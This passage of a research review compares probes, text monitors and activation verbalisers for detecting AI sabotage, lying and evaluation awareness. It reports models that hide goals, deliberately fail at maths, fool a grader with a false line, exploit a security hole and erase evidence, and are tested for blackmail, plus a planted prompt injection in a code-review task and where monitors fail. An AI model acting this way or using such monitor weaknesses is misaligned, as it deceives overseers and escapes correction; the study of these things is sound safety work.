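| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 0% | 94% | 77% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 0% | 79% | 89% |
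| Kimi K3 | 65% | 65% | 89% | 92% |

If the developer can accept 5% false positives, text monitors outperform the probe on two of the three agents. The zeros at 1% arose because the commercial monitors sometimes refused to score a step, or their provider blocked the request, and the researchers counted this as maximum suspicion. Sol also gave the maximum score to many harmless steps. When more than 1% of harmless steps have the highest possible score, any threshold that flags those steps exceeds the 1% limit, so the monitor can't flag anything. Kimi K3, an open model that didn't refuse, could still flag steps within the limit, but on Qwen's runs its detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than the probe's.

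The text monitors saw the user's request, the agent's messages, its actions and their results. They did not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which told it to carry out the side task. The probes read the activations of an agent that had those instructions, so some of their lead may come from indirect access to text the text monitors didn't see. The text monitors were also only prompted, not trained on any of the 153,000 training examples.

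Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that the most powerful text monitors read the chain of thought, but they left it out of their experiment because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. Preparing for that is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that probes beat the text monitors developers can use now. OpenAI's text monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning, so the probes' lead might well shrink or disappear against a monitor with that access.

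The probes were also much weaker on small models. For Qwen3.5-2B, the best probe caught only 14% of sabotage steps at a 1% false-positive rate. This may be because a small model represents less clearly whether it is doing what the user wanted.

The choice of text monitor also matters in research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains an activation monitor on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking and one only on data without it, then tests the monitor on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. For comparison, GPT-4o judges the model's text output. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) as evidence that probes can detect reward hacking in coding tasks.

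### Lies that a model learned in training

Text monitors most clearly outperform classifiers on internal states in a test of lying by Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One model acts on a belief that the user is female, for example by choosing feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

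They compared four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a language model that reads the chain of thought. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the original models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while the language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82.

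Cooney and colleagues point out that the text monitor had an unusual advantage. They had confirmed that the models were lying by looking in the reasoning for evidence that each model believed the opposite of what it said. In the gender example, the model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it. The test therefore can't show how well either kind of detector would do when the reasoning reveals nothing.

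Text monitors have also done well in less controlled settings. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection competition, reports that text monitoring "went much further than we expected". A small language model caught most forms of deception by much larger ones, partly because it could use its own knowledge to estimate the larger model's knowledge. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario, but outside it they could respond to irrelevant signals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar result from AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, where the best text-based investigation tools outperformed those that used internal states.

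One reason may be that a single probe has to detect several types of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the best general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type could improve it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing in advance which type of deception to look for.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with their larger dataset and more complex probes. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, with the chain of thought removed. The AUROC for distinguishing lies about a hidden goal from honest denials was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at maths. These figures aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, which also depends on a good threshold.

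In one of these tests, two models give the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them has the goal. A text monitor that can't see the models' reasoning can do no better than chance. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

This is strong evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the visible answer doesn't. It doesn't show that activations reveal more than the reasoning does. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so all of them could be detected from the reasoning.

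A sophisticated probe may not be necessary either. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the best type of probe at 0.908. It requires access to the output probabilities but no training data.

Another test used false statements that models developed in China make about politically sensitive topics. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers as true or false by reading them, so a text monitor with the right knowledge could also do this task. The probes would be useful to someone whose only monitors were censored in the same way.

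The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues built shows a limit of reading activations. When its system prompt says that the user is a business customer, it steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt says that the user is on the free plan, the model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that in this setting the model may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only with the free-plan prompt would have found almost no sign of the hidden behaviour that the same weights produce for business customers.

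## Is access to the original computation needed, or would rereading the text do?

A probe can outperform a text monitor even when the text contains the same information, because activations are a processed version of the text and may be easier for a small classifier to use. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), for example, probes on Llama-3.1-8B classify requests by the capabilities they require. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, and three simple text classifiers were right about 62% of the time. But a careful person could probably have classified the requests by reading them.

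An overseer who already has a good text monitor needs to know whether reading activations would add anything. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if an observer can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A monitor has native access if it reads the activations of the run that produced the behaviour. Replaying the same tokens also counts, because the text and weights determine the activations, but running the model on an altered transcript doesn't.

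This gives an overseer three ways to judge a finished run.

| What the overseer reads | What this requires |
|---|---|
| The activations of the original run | The model's weights and the exact transcript |
| The same model's activations as it rereads the transcript in another form | The model's weights and the content of the transcript |
| The transcript, using a different model | The content of the transcript |

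If a monitor works no better on the original run's activations than on those from the same model rereading the text, monitoring doesn't require access to the original computation. If activations from a different model reading the text work just as well, it doesn't require the original model's weights either.

### Did the hint change the answer?

Oldfield and colleagues compared native access with rereading by the same model. They used Scruples, the collection of forum posts behind OpenAI's test of flattery, in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model had to choose between two answers, with its written reasoning switched off. It judged each post with and without a hint, in which the user suggested one of the answers. If the hint was that the poster was in the wrong, for example, the researchers labelled the runs like this:

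| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the wrong | In the wrong | The hint changed the answer |
| In the wrong | In the wrong | The hint didn't change the answer |
| Either | Not in the wrong | Left out of the test |

In every remaining transcript, the model agrees with the user. The monitor has to infer whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, since this is not stated in the transcript. The hint changed the answer in 19–30% of the test cases, depending on the model.

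The monitors were of the type described earlier, which reads the frozen cache through extra weights that are off during the conversation. One monitor learned from the original conversations. Three others learned from altered versions, but still had to predict what the hint had done in the original run:

- In the paraphrased control, GPT-5.4-nano reworded the post.
- In the serialised control, the wording stayed the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
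- In the system-prompted control, the wording and the layout stayed the same, but the conversation began with a system prompt explaining that it was a replay.

The researchers trained each monitor five times, with different random splits of the data. These are the average AUROCs:

| What the prediction used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
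| System-prompted control | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialised control | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased control | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only the gap between the model's scores for the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own view, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Native access had an advantage of 0.004 to 0.014 over the better of the two controls that kept the exact wording. The advantage was smallest for Gemma-4-12B, where the 95% confidence interval includes zero. So most of what the monitors learned was also available when the same model reread the conversation in a different format.

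The advantage looks larger as a share of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, an extra 0.014 means the monitor misordered about a third fewer pairs of runs. Monitors with native access also improved faster early in training, which could matter to a developer with few labelled examples.

The score gap (the probability-margin baseline) does well because a model that barely prefers the hinted answer probably needed the hint. It requires only two numbers from the original run and no training. It came within 0.013 of the full monitor on Qwen3-32B but was 0.046 behind on Qwen3-14B.

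*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that predicts whether a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor based on the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities. With only 135 families of questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. A language model that judged the text, but was not trained for the task, did no better than guessing.

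The score gap is less reliable on a second task that Oldfield and colleagues tried, in which a model acts as an agent reviewing proposed code changes. A tool returns the code with a planted note claiming that a human has already approved the change and instructing the model to accept it. The monitor has to predict whether a model that accepted the change would have rejected it without the note. On Qwen3-14B, the score gap had an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.94 for native access and 0.93 for the system-prompted control. This may be because a model that obeys an instruction can be confident in an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given.

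On Gemma-4-12B, however, the score gap reached 0.82, while the monitor with native access reached only 0.80. The researchers suspect that this monitor had too little training data, and the difference could be chance. They couldn't run the task on the two larger models because those models accepted or rejected nearly everything.

### When the exact wording matters

The paraphrased control did much worse than the others, but this doesn't show that native access is valuable, because a monitor that reads only the paraphrase is missing some of the text that determined the original behaviour. For 13–17% of the test posts, the hint changed the model's answer under one wording but not the other. The model followed the hint in both versions, so its answer without the hint must have depended on the wording.

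Oldfield and colleagues then looked only at these posts, using monitors they had already trained and the original wording. Every method did worse on them than on the other posts, and the score gap's AUROC fell the most, by up to 0.275. Many of these posts are probably close calls, where the gap is small whether or not the hint made the difference. Monitors with native access did best on all four models, often by a much wider margin than on the full test.

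That makes native access more useful than the averages suggest, because an overseer is more likely to need help with the hard cases. But each test set had only about 130 to 170 such posts, and the researchers don't claim to know what in the original activations gives the advantage.

In another experiment, on Qwen3-14B, the monitor read a run without the hint and had to predict whether adding it would change the answer. Access to the original computation still helped, so the benefit doesn't come only from detecting traces of the model giving in to the hint. The activations may also show how firmly the model holds a view before anyone challenges it.

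The most extreme case is the test in which researchers added a random vector to the model's activations. Only a monitor that read the altered activations could identify the vector's sign. Access to the original computation was essential in this case because the vector affected the run but was not part of the text or the weights.

The hint experiment shows that an overseer who has the target model's weights loses little by rereading the conversation in another format. It doesn't show how well a separate text monitor would do, because all the controls use the target model's own activations.

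### Does the reader have to be the same model?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. They trained one probe on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether its answer would be correct, and trained other probes to predict the same thing from different models' activations on that question. A probe on a different model can learn how hard the question looks, but it has no access to the knowledge stored in the first model.

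On the full test sets, the models' own activations gave no consistent advantage over another model's. One reason is that the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so signs that one would fail also predicted failure in the other. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The next table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge and MATH tests mathematical reasoning.

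| Model whose answers the probes predict | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Access to the original computation gave a small advantage over rereading the text on factual questions and none in maths. On factual questions, the advantage began at about layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that the probes were detecting whether the model had retrieved the fact. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem than on the model solving it.

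The figures for questions where the models disagree probably exaggerate the advantage. If a probe on another model has partly learned to detect that model's own success, it will be misled on these questions, because one model succeeds and the other fails. The advantage still suggests that each model's activations contain something specific to that model, but it made little difference across a normal mix of questions.

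Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage in predicting the effect of hints. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its own answer to a multiple-choice question, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to make the same predictions about Qwen. Qwen's F1 was 87.0 and Llama's was 70.5. Without training, Qwen scored only 44.4, so it needed training to make these predictions reliably.

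Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a similar comparison with the same two model families and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Each model learned from about 24,000 examples to predict how various edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour or the other model's. Models trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. The researchers are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the task is broad.

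*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the view that models know something about themselves. Observers predicted a model's behaviour on related questions better from its own explanation of an answer than from an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

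An overseer may not need to save the activations of the original run, even where a model has an advantage in these studies. In the hint experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, Qwen read a question and a hint and predicted what it would do. An overseer with the weights could get much of the same benefit by having a trained copy of the model reread the text.

### Giving activations to a strong reader

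Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read activations help a capable language model that already has the transcript. They first had an AI agent search a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although they weren't the limits of its output. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

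A second language model then had to predict whether an edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It saw either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools, which it could use up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, the activation verbaliser that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

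| What the predictor saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With verbaliser | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, and when they had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

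Each tool changed 8–16% of Claude's answers, sometimes for the better, so the predictors weren't ignoring the tools. The verbaliser helped Claude recognise that one of Gemma's errors came from a memorised association and not from the surrounding code. But it misled Claude in another case, where Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from an unrelated tool's default setting. With only the transcript, Claude had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else. When it also had the verbaliser's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

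The verbaliser's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when that part did cause the behaviour, they stated the connection only 0.6% of the time. Vaguer clues to the connection were more common, but most of what they contained could already be learned from the transcript. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by 0.001.

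A verbaliser might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which Anthropic's verbaliser had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour, and tested whether models could guess the cause without it. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The models named the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

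Tests of verbalisers can also overstate how well they work. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined a common test in which a target model reads some text and a verbaliser uses the target's activations to answer a question about it, such as what currency a country in the text uses. They compared two verbalisation methods with an ordinary model that was given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better verbaliser and the ordinary model both averaged 64% accuracy. With Ministral-8B, the verbaliser scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%.

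They then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. When they used every token's activations, this method matched the better verbaliser on most of the six categories. A verbaliser could therefore pass the test by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this problem text inversion and give it as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

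### When the evidence isn't in the text

These results don't rule out a large benefit from activations, because most of the tests leave the evidence in the text. Anyone can look up a country's currency, and a good reader can often notice when a function's input has a misleading name. The argument for reading internal states is strongest when a model has an aim or belief that the conversation doesn't reveal.

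Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the same kinds of tools have helped auditors investigate models that researchers fine-tuned to hide something. An auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model's state but appear nowhere in the conversation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses a test of this kind, in which the oracle must identify a secret word that a model learned in fine-tuning but never outputs.

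Hollinsworth and colleagues provide further evidence from the models that deny having a hidden goal. They gave an activation oracle the models' activations but not the text, and it distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00. At a 2% false-positive rate, however, it detected only 6% of the lies by a model that deliberately fails at maths, and between 13% and 99% of those by the other seven.

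A verbaliser can fail to recover facts that a model has learned when the text doesn't contain them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and fine-tuned a model on their biographies. The model learned many of these facts, but verbalisers that had never seen the biographies recovered none of them from its activations.

In another version, the people had realistic names and real countries, but the researchers had shuffled the countries so that a person's name gave no clue to the right one. When the better verbaliser read the activations of a model that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the correct country 3% of the time and the country that matched the person's name 94% of the time. It was apparently recovering the name and guessing the country from it. These were 8-billion-parameter models and older methods, so current verbalisers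 may do better. Still, an overseer would have no easy way to notice this kind of mistake.

It is also unclear how well success with fine-tuned secrets carries over to aims that a model develops in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave unusual content in the activations, which makes a secret easier to find. In the natural cases that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, and the tools rarely showed how that feature led to the behaviour. The researchers chose questions they could check by editing the prompt, but developers need these tools most when no such check exists. The researchers still consider failure on the checkable questions a bad sign for the harder ones.

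A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. If the conversation never mentions a test, a tool that reads the model's internal states could flag the idea because it is absent from the text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. A correct answer would show whether the model had the suspicion, but not whether the suspicion caused its good behavior. Testing that requires a steering experiment like Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

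## Can internal states be translated into words, and what is lost?

A probe can only detect what its developers trained it to detect. A description of an activation in ordinary language could also reveal something they hadn't thought to look for, and people could read it without understanding vectors. But nobody has a correct description to compare it with. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder deals with this by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone.

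### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the paragraphs must have contained much of the original's information. Training needs no human labels, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

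Both models start as copies of the target, the model whose activations the researchers want to read. One round of training works like this:

1. Run the target on some text and save its residual-stream vector for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. Rescale the vector to length 1 and call it h.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes a description, z.
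3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It outputs a vector, R(z).
4. Subtract R(z) from h, square the differences and add them up. This is the squared error.
5. Adjust both models to reduce the error.

Training minimises the average error over many activations and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn from the error directly, because a small change in its weights causes a small change in R(z). The verbaliser outputs words, which can't change gradually, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower errors more likely.

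Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of someone who always guesses the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the variance explained is 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4,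 and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions are under 500 tokens long, while many of the activations come from longer texts, so the verbaliser can't succeed by copying out the target's whole input, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The warm start prevents this, but it also trains the verbaliser on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

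### What a good reconstruction can leave out

Variance explained weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, and the parts that matter for safety may vary very little. Suppose a model's suspicion of being tested accounts for 1% of the variation in its activations. A description could omit this suspicion entirely and still reach 0.99. A description that reaches 0.75 could omit 25 concepts that each account for 1%, so it doesn't necessarily contain 75% of what an overseer needs to know.

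Squared error can also fail to reward a verbaliser for including useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

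In an alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out some activations that could have produced the noisy copy. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the benefit of the original training, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims.

A description can also mislead a human reader and still allow a perfect reconstruction. If the verbaliser swapped the words "sincere" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, every reconstruction would be as good as before. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this for any consistent relabelling, and concludes that no reconstruction score can certify what a person will learn from the descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst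 and Geld (2026) make the more general point that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

It is less clear how far this happens in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Codes hidden in the exact wording or order are therefore unlikely to matter much, although these changes would not remove false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports a more worrying experiment, in which researchers started a verbaliser from implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as the standard version, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

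In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. Using Anthropic's released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstructions changed little when the text was paraphrased and got much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that the verbaliser gets most of its score from the gist of the text.

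Translating internal states into words seems to lose mainly the details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this by having a language model write a true account of a conversation and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model, acting as the monitor, had to rank the true account highest. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, a monitor that read the verbaliser's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. Other monitors that used the descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 58% to 74% when they only had to identify which conversation an account came from.

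One question in the same study was whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which couldn't be determined from the transcript. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Invented details

Verbalisers also add things. For a text about Korean historical records, the output of Anthropic's verbaliser included a mention of a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the text. Researchers call such inventions confabulations, and this one is typical because the theme was right but the detail was wrong.

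Lek and colleagues measured how common they are in the four verbalisers that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered questions about the original text using only the description. Another compared each claim in the description with the text.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
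| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions were useful as a whole, even though the text did not support most of their claims. The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because a true statement about something the model represented internally but that is absent from the text would also count as unsupported. But that does not explain many of the errors. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

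It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat for Claude models. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest ways to judge which claims in the descriptions to trust. Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens compared with those that appear once. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

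Developers can train against false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ended training with a short phase in which a language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same scoring throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

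All these checks use claims about the text, which an overseer could verify by reading it. The most valuable claims would be about the model's own suspicions and intentions, but nobody can check those by reading the text. If a verbaliser often gets the text wrong, there is less reason to trust its claims about suspicions and intentions, though it might conceivably be more accurate about those.

### Does the model suspect a test?

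Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to validate one claim of this harder kind, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They flagged the transcript if a language model found a reference to a test or benchmark in any of the 50 descriptions.

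This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never stated a suspicion in its text. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude for coding, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so there was a reason for the descriptions to mention evaluations.

The researchers treat 4% as the approximate noise level, so they count rates above 5%. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which makes an evaluation with a rate just above 5% weak evidence of anything.

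Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- Transcripts from evaluations generally had higher rates than transcripts from ordinary use.
- When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell on every one, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.
- On six evaluations, adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

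I find the steering result the most informative of these because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. Comparing tests with ordinary use, or rewriting a prompt, changes the text, so a verbaliser that only responded to test-like wording would produce the same pattern. Steering shows that the verbaliser can detect a representation of testing in the activations, though one that the researchers put there.

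The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance (about 1 in 290) of mentioning a test, the method would flag 16% of transcripts. Taking more tokens from each transcript would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method only to compare evaluations or conditions.

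The blackmail test checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In this test, by contrast, the written text showed suspicion of being tested more often than the verbaliser's descriptions did. Part of the reason is that the verbaliser described only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, and the model stated its suspicion in only a small part of that response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to that statement didn't mention a test. An overseer relying on the verbaliser alone would have missed suspicions that the model had written down.

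Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two objections to the easier approach of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation looked like a test. The question may prompt the model to connect clues that it hadn't connected at the time, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly. The verbaliser gets one activation and no transcript, so it should have less opportunity to work out something new, though the researchers describe this argument as speculation.

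### A grader in the activations

While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training run in which the model's instructions for a task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and began its script with the line "No_macro_used=True". Its text did not explain why. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it.

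A careful reader of the script could have seen that the line was false. The descriptions added a motive, which matters because the same line might have been left over from an earlier draft. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case, in which an early version of the same model exploited a security hole to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. These actions were also visible, and the verbaliser described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also used verbalisers to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

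Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this kind of reasoning affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers then changed the reward in the descriptions to a penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

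This is better evidence than a plausible description, because a false account of the activation would probably not have produced the right change. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

Sometimes a description leads researchers to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers had not. They then found such data, which confirms that the descriptions were a useful lead.

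### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

The largest test of usefulness gave the tools to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, reward models (the automated judges used in training) have 52 peculiar preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The agent had to discover the underlying cause of this behavior, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

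Agents with a verbaliser could find this without seeing any of the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, then found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They showed individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not what connected them.

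These results warrant some caution. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rubric because it gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The correction was reasonable, but it also favours the tool they were testing. The verbaliser didn't help the agents find significantly more of the peculiar preferences. When agents could search the documents that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the verbaliser added no benefit.

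The result also depended on which layer the verbaliser read. The successful one read activations from just before the middle of the model. Verbalisers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual preferences but never the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use, and if a description left out the hidden aim, they couldn't tell from it that another layer contained that aim.

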